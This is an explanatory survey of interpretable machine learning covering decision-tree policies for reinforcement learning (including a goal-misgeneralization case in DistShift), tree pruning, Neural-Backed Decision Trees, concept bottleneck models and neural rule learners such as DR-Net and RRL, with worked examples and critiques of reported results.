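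The MountainCar trees are the easiest to understand, with an average of 23 nodes. Marton and colleagues print one whose main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already rolling, which builds up speed until the car gets over the hill. The car's position mostly determines how hard it accelerates. The rule is easy to check because a person would rock a car out of a ditch the same way.

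### An agent that had learned the wrong goal

A policy can earn full reward in training without having learned the intended task. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Marton and colleagues looked for it in DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. The goal is always in the top right corner, and the lava doesn't move. They limited the agent's view to three by three squares so they could draw the tree.

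SYMPOL solved the task consistently, but its tree mainly kept an empty space on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall rather than looking for the goal. This worked in the training room because the wall there leads to the goal. The tree also kept the agent from stepping into lava but gave it no way around. A reader of the tree would expect the agent to fail as soon as the goal or the lava moved, and it did. In one rearranged room, it got stuck at the lava. In another, it reached a square with the goal on its left instead of an empty space, walked past the goal and got stuck at the lava again.

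They then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree has seven tests, four of which look for the goal:

```
goal directly left?
  yes: turn left
  no:  goal directly right?
         yes: turn right
         no:  wall two squares ahead?
                yes: goal diagonally ahead on the right?
                       yes: lava directly right?
                              yes: turn left
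                              no:  move forward
                       no:  goal directly ahead?
                              yes: move forward
                              no:  turn left
                no:  lava directly ahead?
                       yes: turn right
                       no:  move forward
```

When neither the goal nor lava is in view, the agent walks straight ahead until a wall is two squares away, then turns left. On open floor, it circles the room one square in from the wall until the goal appears beside it. This search is sensible for an agent with no memory and such a small view, and the agent reached the goal in both rearranged rooms.

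Marton and colleagues describe the new agent as having learned to avoid lava, but the tree contains an exception. Suppose the agent has lava directly ahead, a wall two squares ahead, the goal diagonally ahead on the right, and no lava in the square to its right. The tree checks the right-hand square, finds no lava and moves the agent forward into the lava. Checking the square ahead instead would fix the mistake. It isn't clear whether the random rooms ever contain this arrangement, but a reader can find the problem without running the agent. The exception supports the claim that people can check such a tree, but it also shows that researchers can publish a tree of only seven tests without noticing an error in it.

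The case is good evidence that reading a policy can reveal a wrong goal before the policy fails, but weak evidence that reading is better than testing. DistShift was designed to expose this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for, and they didn't ask anyone else to find the fault from the tree alone. Moving the goal and watching the agent would have revealed the same fault in a network within seconds. The researchers also illustrate the failure and the repair with individual runs, not with success rates over many rooms. The tree's tests are about goals, walls and lava, which any reader understands. A wrong goal would be much harder to spot in a 55-node tree for LunarLander, which compares speeds and angles with thresholds.

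Marton and colleagues argue that a copied tree would be less reliable to read because it may behave differently from the network. This hardly applies in DistShift, where the depth-5 copy had an average reward of 0.952, the network 0.951 and SYMPOL 0.939. As with the bank's hardened rules, a mismatch misleads readers only if the original model stays in use. If the copy replaces it, one can measure any loss of reward in advance.

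### Pruning a copied tree

That loss depends on the size of the copy. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and measured how reward changed as they pruned the trees. They used ten environments: CartPole, Acrobot, Pendulum, two versions each of LunarLander and MountainCar, and the simulated bodies HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d.

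Before pruning, most trees scored close to the networks they copied. On Pendulum, the tree averaged −207 and the network −174. This loss was far smaller than in the SYMPOL comparison, where a copy of depth 8 had at most 256 leaves and learned from only about 12,500 recorded steps. Copying was much less successful for two of the simulated bodies, with the reward falling from 8,898 to 5,023 on HalfCheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on Walker2d. On the standard LunarLander, the copy outscored its network, 233 to 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest the network may have overfitted.

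They compared three pruning strategies:

- **Maximum depth** cuts off everything below a chosen depth and replaces it with the most common action there.
- **Maximum impurity** turns a node into a leaf once a single action dominates the recorded situations that reach it, measured by Gini impurity.
- **Adaptive constrained pruning** runs the policy, counts how often the agent visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and runs the policy again. If the reward has dropped too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, so that it keeps only the nodes whose removal does the damage. A tree with 1,024 leaves starts with batches of 32.

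After every cut, they also merge neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, as Moayyedi and Yang did with the bridge tree.

The text and the printed algorithm set different limits on how far the score may fall. Suppose the original tree scores 236.5, each step may lose up to 5% of that score, and the overall floor is 80% of it, or 189.2. If the current tree scores 195, the step limit is 183.2, which is below the floor, so under the rule in the text the next tree must score at least 189.2. The algorithm uses the lower of the two limits instead of the higher one, so it accepts 183.2. It can then accept another 5% loss at each later step, so the floor doesn't hold.

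In most environments, reward fell slowly at first and then sharply beyond some point. Adaptive pruning did best in most of them, and it reduced the CartPole tree to six leaves without lowering its performance. Pruning sometimes raised the reward, as on Acrobot. The figures for adaptive pruning on the continuous version of LunarLander show how uneven the process can be:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
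|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 121, and removing one more leaf lowered the reward by 38 points. Stopping the pruning at the first large drop would have missed the best small tree. But rewards vary so much between episodes that some of these differences may be luck, and choosing the tree with the highest average tends to favor lucky results. The chosen tree should therefore be tested on new episodes.

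A tree with 32 leaves has 63 nodes, about as many as SYMPOL's LunarLander trees, which averaged 55 nodes and a reward of −57. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the task, but it suggests that a small tree can land the spacecraft and that SYMPOL's training failed to find one. A likely reason, which Marton gives, is that the gradient shows whether a node's current feature is suitable but not which other feature would be better, so the search for good features is partly trial and error. A greedy method that learns from a good network's recordings can compare all the features directly.

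Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves and acknowledge that this may not match what people find readable. They also record each accepted cut with its effect on reward, so a reviewer can see what the shorter tree no longer does. This record is useful because average reward is a poor guide to rare situations. If a branch prevents a loss of 300 points in one episode out of 1,000, removing it lowers the average by 0.3, which is too little to notice next to a standard deviation of 95. Average reward also doesn't reflect situations that never occur in the test environment. In the original DistShift room, following the wall is enough to reach the goal, so pruning based only on reward there can remove the tests that an agent needs when the goal moves.

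## Neural-Backed Decision Trees: a tree on top of an image network

Most of the trees so far test measured quantities, such as an account balance or the speed of a cart. A photograph contains only pixels, and a single pixel is almost no help in identifying what the picture shows. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) processes the pixels with an ordinary image network and replaces only the network's last layer with a tree. The resulting Neural-Backed Decision Tree sorts a picture into a broad group, such as animals, before assigning it a specific class, such as "dog".

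### Grouping the classes by their weights

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn each picture into a list of numbers, its representation. The last layer holds one weight vector per class. To score a class, it multiplies the representation by that class's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then picks the class with the highest score. Classes with similar vectors get similar scores, so the network easily confuses them. Wan and colleagues use the similarity between vectors to build the tree.

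Suppose a network has four classes and represents each picture with three numbers:

| Class | Weight vector |
|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 0) |
| cat | (2, −1, 0) |
| ship | (−2, 0, 1) |
| plane | (−2, 0, −1) |

Agglomerative clustering starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, is 0.6 for dog and cat, 0.6 for ship and plane, and −0.8 for every other pair. So dog merges with cat, ship merges with plane, and the root joins the two groups. Each group's vector is the average of its class vectors, (2, 0, 0) for the animals and (−2, 0, 0) for the vehicles.

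Wan and colleagues built the hierarchy from the network's weights instead of taking it from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes, although birds and planes both tend to appear against the sky in photographs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the tree built from weights classified 77.09% of pictures correctly, compared with 74.08% for the WordNet tree. Researchers still use the weight-based procedure, for instance in *HCL-FF* (2026).

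### Hard and soft routing

At each node, the tree scores each child by taking the dot product of its vector with the image's representation. Suppose a photo of a ship has the representation (0.05, 0.1, 1.5). At the root, "animal" scores 0.1 and "vehicle" scores −0.1. Hard routing follows the higher score at every node, so it takes the animal branch and ends at "dog". Soft routing turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and multiplies them along each path, as in a soft decision tree. It then picks the most probable leaf.

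| | dog | cat | ship | plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's class score | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Path probability | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The root assigns "animal" a probability of only 55%, while the vehicle node assigns "ship" 95%, so soft routing correctly predicts "ship". As in other soft trees, though, the chosen path can take the less likely branch at the root.

Because a group's vector is an average, its score is the average of the class scores below it:

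$$x \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{dog}} + w_{\text{cat}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x \cdot w_{\text{dog}} + x \cdot w_{\text{cat}})$$

The whole tree can therefore run on the class scores that the network already produces, and Wan and colleagues implement it this way. The network computes the score for "dog" before the tree branches at the root, so the path "animal, then dog" does not show the network refining an initial classification, although it looks that way.

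Averaging can also cause errors. A photo of a dog might have the representation (−0.25, 3, 0.1). The network scores dog at 2.5, cat at −3.5, ship at 0.6 and plane at 0.4, which gives "dog" a probability of 78%. But the very low score for "cat" pulls the animal average down to −0.5, below the vehicles' 0.5, so hard and soft routing both end at "ship".

### Training the tree's decisions

Errors like this are common in a network that was never trained with the tree. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18, a standard network, was 75.92% accurate. Running its last layer as a tree lowered accuracy to 61.93% with soft routing and 57.63% with hard routing.

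Wan and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the tree supervision loss, which is the cross-entropy of the path probabilities. The dog photo's correct path has a probability of 0.27, so its loss is 1.32, almost all of it from the root. Gradient descent then changes the class vectors and the earlier layers so that the animal average rises relative to the vehicle average. The new loss has a weight of 0 at first, because class vectors mean little early in training, and its weight grows steadily while that of the ordinary loss falls. Wan and colleagues retrained most networks from scratch this way, but fine-tuned already trained networks where they couldn't reproduce the original accuracy.

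They report that this loss beat a separate cross-entropy at each node by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100. For a single image, though, the two losses as printed differ only by a constant factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The advantage must come from how the losses are weighted or how they are averaged over images.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The fourth column shows the retrained network when it uses its ordinary last layer instead of the tree.

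| Dataset (classes) | Network | Original network | Retrained network | Hard tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | ResNet18 | 94.97 | | 94.50 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | WideResNet | 97.62 | | 97.55 | 97.55 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | ResNet18 | 75.92 | 76.96 | 74.29 | 77.09 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | WideResNet | 82.09 | 82.87 | 82.21 | 82.97 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | ResNet18 | 64.13 | 66.55 | 61.60 | 63.77 |
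| TinyImageNet (200) | WideResNet | 67.65 | 68.51 | 64.39 | 67.72 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | ResNet18 | 60.76 | | | 61.26 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | EfficientNet | 77.23 | | | 76.60 |

The soft tree's accuracy is at most 0.7 points below the original network's, and sometimes higher. This is partly due to the extra training, which also improved the network without the tree. On TinyImageNet, the retrained ResNet18 was more than 2 points ahead of the tree built on it. Hard routing, which produces a literal sequence of decisions, lowered accuracy by up to 3.3 points. That is still a small loss for a decision tree on photographs, because the network does nearly all the computation.

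### What a node tests

The clustering produces unnamed groups, so Wan and colleagues name each one after the most specific WordNet category that covers all its classes. Dog and cat, for example, become "mammal". The name depends only on the classes in the group, not on what the network responds to in the picture. WordNet also has no suitable category for some groups that make visual sense, such as pencil and wire, which are both cylindrical, or fish and boat, which both appear in water. In *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), an article about the method, Wan and colleagues say they found names for only some of the nodes on ImageNet.

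The groups also depend on the network. WideResNet's tree for CIFAR-10 separates animals from vehicles, while the tree from a smaller network, which was 4 points less accurate, groups frogs, cats and airplanes together. Wan and colleagues conclude that interpretability improves with accuracy, but two trees are weak evidence for that.

"Neural-Backed Decision Trees" treats each node's name as a hypothesis and tests it on classes that the network never saw in training. For "animal or vehicle", the test is to pass pictures of, say, elephants through the node and count how many go to the animal side. If few do, the paper tries another name. With WideResNet, 80% to 95% of the pictures in the unseen classes shown in the paper went to the predicted side.

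The tree built on ResNet18 did less well. Its root sent 74.79% of pictures from 71 unseen classes to the correct side of "animal or vehicle". An ordinary ResNet18 scored 66.08%, judged by whether the class it predicted was an animal or a vehicle. The tree's lead grew to 16 points at a node named "carnivore or ungulate" (ungulates are hoofed animals), but the node had only two options, while the ordinary network could also answer "truck" and be marked wrong. A node named "placental or vertebrate" was right 54.89% of the time. The name makes little sense, since placental mammals are vertebrates.

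Wan and colleagues also tested the tree on pictures that fit neither name well, and water and fur evidently affected its decisions. It sent 88% of seashore pictures, which contained no vehicles, to a vehicle group that they describe as having a "blue context", mostly to "ship". It classified 90% of teddy bears as animals, most often as dogs.

The test on unseen classes can't rule out such explanations. Photographs of animals and vehicles differ in several ways at once, including surface (fur or metal), outline (curved or straight) and background (field or road). A node that responded to any one of these differences would send most elephants to the animal side. A high score shows that the name predicts the node's choices on those pictures, but not which property produced them. Pictures that combine these properties in unusual ways, such as a dog on the deck of a ship or a truck in a meadow,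 would be more informative. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, make a similar point about classifiers trained to detect a concept inside a network, which can find the information there without explaining how the network uses it.

A condition on tabular data, such as "balance at least 10,354.5", uses a quantity that exists outside the model, so a bank employee can look it up and repeat the test. Even if a category is badly documented, someone can correct it by going back to the records. A reader of the image tree can see whether a picture shows an animal, but can't tell whether the root tested for one. With ResNet18, the root compares two weighted sums of 512 learned features, none of which has a name. So the tree doesn't show which parts of the picture mattered or give a useful ranking of features.

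The tree does show which decisions were uncertain. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for pictures with one very uncertain decision among otherwise confident ones. About half of the top results contained two objects, either of which could have been the correct label. This search is useful for cleaning a dataset, whether or not the node names are right.

### Conditions made of named concepts

Other researchers have tried to build the names into the model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for named concepts, such as "has wings", and then predicts the class from those scores. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) arrange the concepts in a tree. They use CLIP, a network that maps pictures and phrases to vectors in the same 512-dimensional space, and score each phrase by how closely its vector matches the picture's. Each node has its own phrases. For a photo of a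 cat, the root uses "facial markings" and "fur texture" to choose animals over vehicles.

Requiring named concepts reduces the design's accuracy from 94.67% to 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.73% to 85.44% on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. Without this requirement, the design is close to a Neural-Backed Decision Tree.

The phrases' scores also carry information about the class that the phrases don't describe, which is called leakage. When Wang and Paschke replaced the phrases with random strings of dictionary words, the tree still classified 76.46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 91.59% for meaningful phrases and 10% for guessing. A model without a tree got 89.20% with random phrases. Even a meaningless phrase picks out a direction in CLIP's space, and measurements along a few dozen directions preserve much of CLIP's information about the picture. The tree limits leakage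 because each prediction uses fewer phrases, but its explanations can still include concepts that aren't in the picture, such as "orange streaks" on a kingfisher that has none.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared learned concepts with human labels. In one dataset of computer-drawn objects, the task was to recognise a red pill shape. A model that learned its concepts from the true labels had an F1 score of 0.99 on the task and an average AUC of 0.99 on the concepts. A model that learned them from CLIP had an F1 score of 0.96 but a concept AUC of only 0.31, below the 0.5 that random scores would give. Its concepts were therefore useless as descriptions, even though it did the task well.

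Human labels don't guarantee sound concepts either. On photos of celebrities, the model trained with them had a concept AUC of 0.75 and scored 0.41 on a leakage scale from 0 to 1. But no model scored above 0.10 for leakage on bird photos, so leakage depends heavily on the data.

One way to reduce leakage is to round the concept scores. Scores of 0.62 and 0.71 for "ulcer" both mean that an ulcer is present, but the difference between them can carry other information about the picture. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns each score into a yes or no and learns AND and OR rules over the answers. The model correctly classified skin conditions as benign or malignant in 75.95% of cases, compared with 76.47% for the best model with unrounded concepts. On a separate collection of skin photos,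 it scored 73.46% against 64.25%.

Rounding alone doesn't explain this, because another model with yes-or-no concepts but no rules got only 63.77% on the new photos. The F1 score was less favourable than accuracy, falling from 75.90% to 63.42%, though the other models lost even more. The concepts had an average F1 of just 52% on the original collection, so the model may apply a rule about ulcers that a doctor finds sensible to skin that has none.

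*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage that retrains a model with shuffled concepts. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should drop to the level of guessing. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, but a concept without leakage can still describe the image incorrectly.

Experts can also write the rules. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) starts from such rules. The one for green metallic sweat bees, for example, requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body. The system picks the rule that best fits the predicted concepts and the classifier's label, allowing for how often each predictor errs. The terms keep their entomological meanings, but Mirhaji and colleagues state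 that the rule doesn't reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

Another option is to put a plain question at every node and have a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text, answer it. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three older models on four datasets. Asking directly for the class was more accurate in all 12 combinations. With the tree, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.90% to 76.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.50% to 34.60% on handwritten digits. As in hard routing, one wrong answer permanently rules out the correct class. The models also answered the questions 9.5 to 13.8 points more accurately from the class name alone than from the picture alone, so they could often describe a class correctly but failed to recognise it in a picture.

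Plain questions let a reader find mistakes in the tree itself. In a CIFAR-10 tree printed in *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), one node sends animals with antlers to "deer" and those without to "horse". Most female deer have no antlers, so a correct answer at that node classifies them as horses.

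## DR-Net: a two-layer network that reads as a set of rules

*Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) presents the Decision Rules Network, or DR-Net, a small network that learns to combine ready-made conditions on tabular data, such as "age at most 50", into a set of rules. Each neuron in the first layer acts as an AND of some of the conditions, so it represents one rule. The single neuron in the second layer acts as an OR of the rules, so DR-Net predicts "yes" if any rule holds and "no" otherwise.

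### One neuron, one rule

Every input to DR-Net has to be 0 or 1. A colour becomes one input per possible colour, and an age becomes a series of comparisons. With thresholds at 25, 50 and 75, a 30-year-old gets 0 for "at most 25" and 1 for both "at most 50" and "at most 75". The thresholds depend on the distribution of the data and stay fixed during training, which only determines which of them the rules use.

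A neuron in the first layer computes

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i - \sum_{w_i>0} w_i + 1$$

and outputs 1 if y equals 1, and 0 otherwise. The middle term subtracts all the positive weights, so the neuron's offset changes whenever they do. As a result, y can never exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0.

Suppose the weights are +2 for "balance at least 10,000", −1 for "existing loan" and 0 for "age at most 25". The only positive weight is 2, so y = 2x₁ − x₂ − 2 + 1.

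| High balance | Existing loan | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The neuron therefore represents the rule "balance at least 10,000 and no existing loan", which does not include age. Weights of 0.02 and −0.01 would give the same rule, so the size of a weight does not show how relevant a feature is.

The size of a weight does matter during training, because y drops by that amount when the weight's condition fails. DR-Net uses a straight-through estimator that passes on a gradient only if y is at least 0. In the table, the applicant with a high balance and a loan can still change the weights, but the two with low balances can't. A rule therefore learns only from applicants who match it or narrowly miss it.

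In the second layer, each rule has an on-off switch. The layer's neuron counts the switched-on rules that hold, subtracts 0.5 and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. During training, a sigmoid turns this result into a probability, which is 0.62 if one rule holds and 0.82 if two do. For an applicant the bank should approve, a second matching rule lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.20, although the decision stays the same. Minimising the prediction loss therefore encourages overlapping rules, which give people more to read, and pruning has to counteract this.

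Both layers use hard outputs for prediction, so the written rules always give the same prediction as the network. However, the rules explain approvals better than denials, because an approved applicant can see which rule applied but a denied applicant learns only that none did.

### Pruning with masks

A condition stays in a rule until its weight is exactly zero. Qiao and colleagues therefore use L0 regularisation, which penalises the number of nonzero weights regardless of their size. They multiply each first-layer weight by a mask that is either 0 or 1. During training the masks are random, and gradient descent adjusts the probability that each one equals 1. The second-layer switches are masks too. *TT-Sparse* (2026) instead fixes in advance how many inputs a node may use.

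Let πⱼ be the probability that rule j is switched on, πᵢⱼ the probability that it keeps condition i, and m the number of first-layer neurons. The penalty is

$$L_R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \pi_j\Big(1 + \sum_i \pi_{ij}\Big)$$

This is the expected number of rules plus the expected number of conditions, divided by m. Qiao and colleagues give an example that predicts a low risk of heart disease:

```
if age at most 50
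or not a smoker
or cholesterol at most 130 and blood pressure at most 120
then low risk
```

The rule set has three rules and four conditions, so its complexity is 7. If the probability of keeping the last rule fell to 0.1, that rule would add 0.3 to the total instead of 3. If pruning removes all of a rule's conditions, the rule holds for everyone, and the model always predicts "yes" unless the second layer switches that rule off.

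Qiao and colleagues train the two layers in turn. They first adjust the rules for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with the switches fixed, then adjust the switches with the rules fixed. The second phase can drop redundant rules and bring back useful ones. They found this more effective than training both layers together, possibly because each phase has fewer options to search.

### Accuracy and size on four datasets

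The four datasets cover telescope signals (Magic), incomes (Adult), credit risk (HELOC) and home prices (House). Besides RIPPER, the comparison includes Bayesian Rule Sets, which selects from a list of candidate rules, and column generation, which builds rules by approximately solving an integer program. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the number of rules plus conditions in brackets.

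| Method | Magic | Adult | HELOC | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-Net | 84.42 (109) | 82.97 (86) | 69.71 (14) | above 83.90 (85) |
| Column generation | 83.68 (113) | 82.67 (120) | 68.65 (3) | 83.90 (29) |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 81.44 (40) | 79.35 (17) | 69.42 (17) | 83.04 (31) |
| RIPPER | 82.22 (189) | 81.67 (118) | 69.67 (73) | 82.47 (328) |
| CART | 80.56 | 78.87 | 60.61 | 82.37 |
| Random forest | 86.47 | 82.64 | 70.30 | 88.70 |
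| Deep network | 87.07 | 84.33 | 70.64 | 88.84 |

DR-Net was the most accurate rule learner on all four datasets but never the simplest. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.04 points over RIPPER on HELOC, where the standard errors were 1 to 2 points. On that dataset, DR-Net needed about a fifth as many rules and conditions as RIPPER. Column generation needed only 3, but was about one point less accurate. CART's low scores are weak evidence against trees, because Qiao and colleagues set its maximum depth to 100, which is too high to restrict a tree much.

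The totals also don't show how long each rule is. On Adult, DR-Net's total works out to about six rules, averaging 13.5 conditions each. Column generation used about 25 rules with fewer than four conditions each. DR-Net's total is lower, but many readers would probably find a four-condition rule easier to check than one with 13 or 14.

### A re-test with ten rules

Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, re-ran DR-Net as a competitor to their own method, NeuRules, and got much worse results. Its average F1 score was 0.56, the lowest of nine methods, while RIPPER scored 0.73 and NeuRules 0.79. The two experiments differ in several ways:

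| | Qiao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 4, each with over 10,000 rows | 22, with 155 to 45,312 rows |
| Measure | accuracy | weighted F1 |
| Limit on rules | 50 | 10 |
| Epochs | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Strength of pruning | tuned for each dataset | one setting for all |

Weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. The use of weighted F1 explains little of the gap, because DR-Net's average accuracy in the re-test was also low, at 0.62. The two groups had three datasets in common. DR-Net's accuracy in the re-test was about the same as in 2021 on Adult (0.82), but 7 points lower on Magic (0.77) and 11 points lower on HELOC (0.59).

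The limit of ten rules may have hurt DR-Net on Magic, where it had used about 18 rules in 2021. RIPPER also lost about 4 points there. But on HELOC, DR-Net had used only about two rules, so the limit can't be the main problem.

Tuning is a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues chose one setting for each method using five other datasets and kept it for all 22. For DR-Net, they chose the largest number of epochs and the weakest penalty on conditions that they had tried, which suggests that a wider search might have found a better setting. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022) trained DR-Net for 10,000 epochs instead of the default 2,000 because DR-Net's developers recommended this for learning sparse rules. In the re-test, DR-Net's rules had a median of 21 conditions and a mean of 54.

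A rule with 54 conditions will hold for almost nobody, and DR-Net answers "no" when no rule holds. On three datasets, its scores are almost exactly what a model would get by answering "no" every time:

| Dataset | DR-Net, accuracy | Always "no", accuracy | DR-Net, F1 | Always "no", F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Ring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Drug Response | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

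The "no" columns follow from the class sizes that Xu and colleagues list, but this explanation is an inference because they don't report individual predictions. A poor setting can also make an established method perform badly. RIPPER's F1 score of 0.03 on juvenile offending data is what it would get by always answering "yes".

DR-Net had the best or joint best score on four datasets, all with over 3,600 rows and almost entirely yes-or-no features. On the nine datasets with fewer than 1,500 rows, its F1 averaged only 0.40. The re-test doesn't refute the 2021 results, which Qiao and colleagues obtained with careful tuning on large datasets. But the other neural rule learners in the re-test went through the same tuning procedure as DR-Net and scored at least 0.75, so DR-Net is a risky choice for anyone who wants one setting for every dataset.

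### NAND neurons and a second way to prune

In 2023, DR-Net's developers published alternative formulations in which both layers have continuous weights. The new OR neuron subtracts its negative weights instead of its positive ones:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i - \sum_{w_i<0} w_i$$

Here 0 means false and anything above 0 means true. Another version uses only NAND neurons, each of which outputs the opposite of an AND. It represents the same rule sets, because "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". As one would expect, its accuracy was about the same.

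The new OR neuron can also give a rule a negative weight, which negates the rule. Negating "high balance and no loan" produces two rules, "low balance" and "existing loan". If the original rule had many conditions, nearly everyone matches at least one of the rules produced by negating it. On the Adult dataset, this occasionally made training accuracy drop from about 84% to 25%, roughly the share of "yes" cases in the data, before recovering one epoch later.

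Continuous weights can also be pruned more simply, by penalising the logarithm of each weight's size and deleting weights below a threshold. This penalty pushes small weights towards zero harder than large ones. The method reduced 1,000 initial rules to fewer than 125, but changing the strength of the penalty had no clear effect on the number of rules. With L0 masks, a stronger penalty consistently left fewer rules, so the masks give better control over how many remain.

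All these versions still sort inputs into only two classes. Qiao and colleagues suggested handling more classes with a separate rule set for each and a way to break ties. *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) tried separate rule sets for recognising hand gestures by radar, but the rule sets overlapped, so it switched to RL-Net, a related network that puts its rules in a fixed order.

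### The Rule-based Representation Learner

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) handles overlapping rules with a weighted vote. Its Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL) has one or more logical layers, each containing both AND and OR nodes. A node can take the outputs of earlier nodes as its conditions. The last layer gives every rule a weight for each class, adds up the weights of the rules that hold, and predicts the class with the highest total.

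For each numerical feature, RRL randomly draws up to 50 lower and 50 upper bounds before training, then learns which ones to use. As in DR-Net, these thresholds stay fixed during training.

*Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, shows a complete model with six rules. The model predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease.

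| Rule | Weight for no Alzheimer's | Weight for Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| AV45 > 1.222 and entorhinal volume ≤ 3,874 | −0.24 | 0.80 |
| FAQ > 0.5 and ADAS13 > 15.5 | −0.51 | 0.74 |
| FDG > 1.24 and hippocampus volume > 5,900 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| ABETA > 573.2 and hippocampus volume > 6,128 and CDRSB ≤ 1.75 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| AV45 > 1.176 and TAU > 201.5 | −0.41 | 0.21 |
| LDELTOTAL > 3.5 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
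| Starting value | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The abbreviations stand for brain scans, spinal fluid measurements and cognitive tests. If only the top and bottom rules hold for a patient, the totals are 0.12 for no Alzheimer's and 0.91 for Alzheimer's. If the two hippocampus rules also hold, the totals become 0.89 and 0.14, and the prediction changes to no Alzheimer's. In DR-Net, one matching rule is enough to determine the prediction, but here a reader has to check all six. A patient who matches no rule is predicted to have Alzheimer's because of the starting value, which is easy to overlook.

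The weights show which rules count most, something DR-Net doesn't provide, but people can still misread them. Wang and colleagues list the five highest-weighted rules for a bank's telephone sales campaign and conclude that middle-aged, married people with low balances are more likely to open a deposit account. But two of the five rules have no condition on marriage, and one sets no upper limit on the balance.

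### Gradient grafting

RRL stores a weight between 0 and 1 for each possible condition of a node, and the hard rule includes the condition if the weight exceeds 0.5. For training, RRL also computes a soft version of each node. In its basic form, the soft AND of inputs hⱼ with weights wⱼ is

$$\prod_j \big(1 - w_j(1-h_j)\big)$$

Suppose a rule requires "homeowner", with a weight of 0.6, and "five years in the same job", with a weight of 0.7. An applicant meets neither condition, so the hard output is 0, but the correct output is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the hard output is −1. The soft output is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and its slopes with respect to the two weights are −0.3 and −0.4.

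Gradient grafting multiplies the slope of the loss at the hard output by the slopes of the soft output. With a step size of 0.4, the weights fall to 0.48 and 0.54, and the homeowner condition drops out of the rule. This resembles the straight-through estimator, but Wang and colleagues use that name for a method that computes the soft slopes at the rounded weights. Both starting weights round to 1 here, so each slope is multiplied by 0 because the other condition also failed, and the weights don't change. In their experiments, RRL didn't learn properly with that method.

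Another problem is that multiplying many numbers below 1 makes the slope with respect to each factor very small. With 100 factors of 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Wang and colleagues replace the product v with 1/(1 − log v), which raises the slope to about 0.008 and still gives 1 when every condition holds.

The difference between the soft and hard outputs also grows from layer to layer. In a worked example from the 2023 paper, the first layer's hard outputs are 1 and 0, while its soft outputs are 0.994 and 0.147. Passing the soft outputs to the next layer would add to the error, so Wang and colleagues feed the hard outputs into each soft layer and graft the gradients at every layer. RRL with four logical layers didn't train well before this change. Afterwards, three layers fitted the training data better than one or two.

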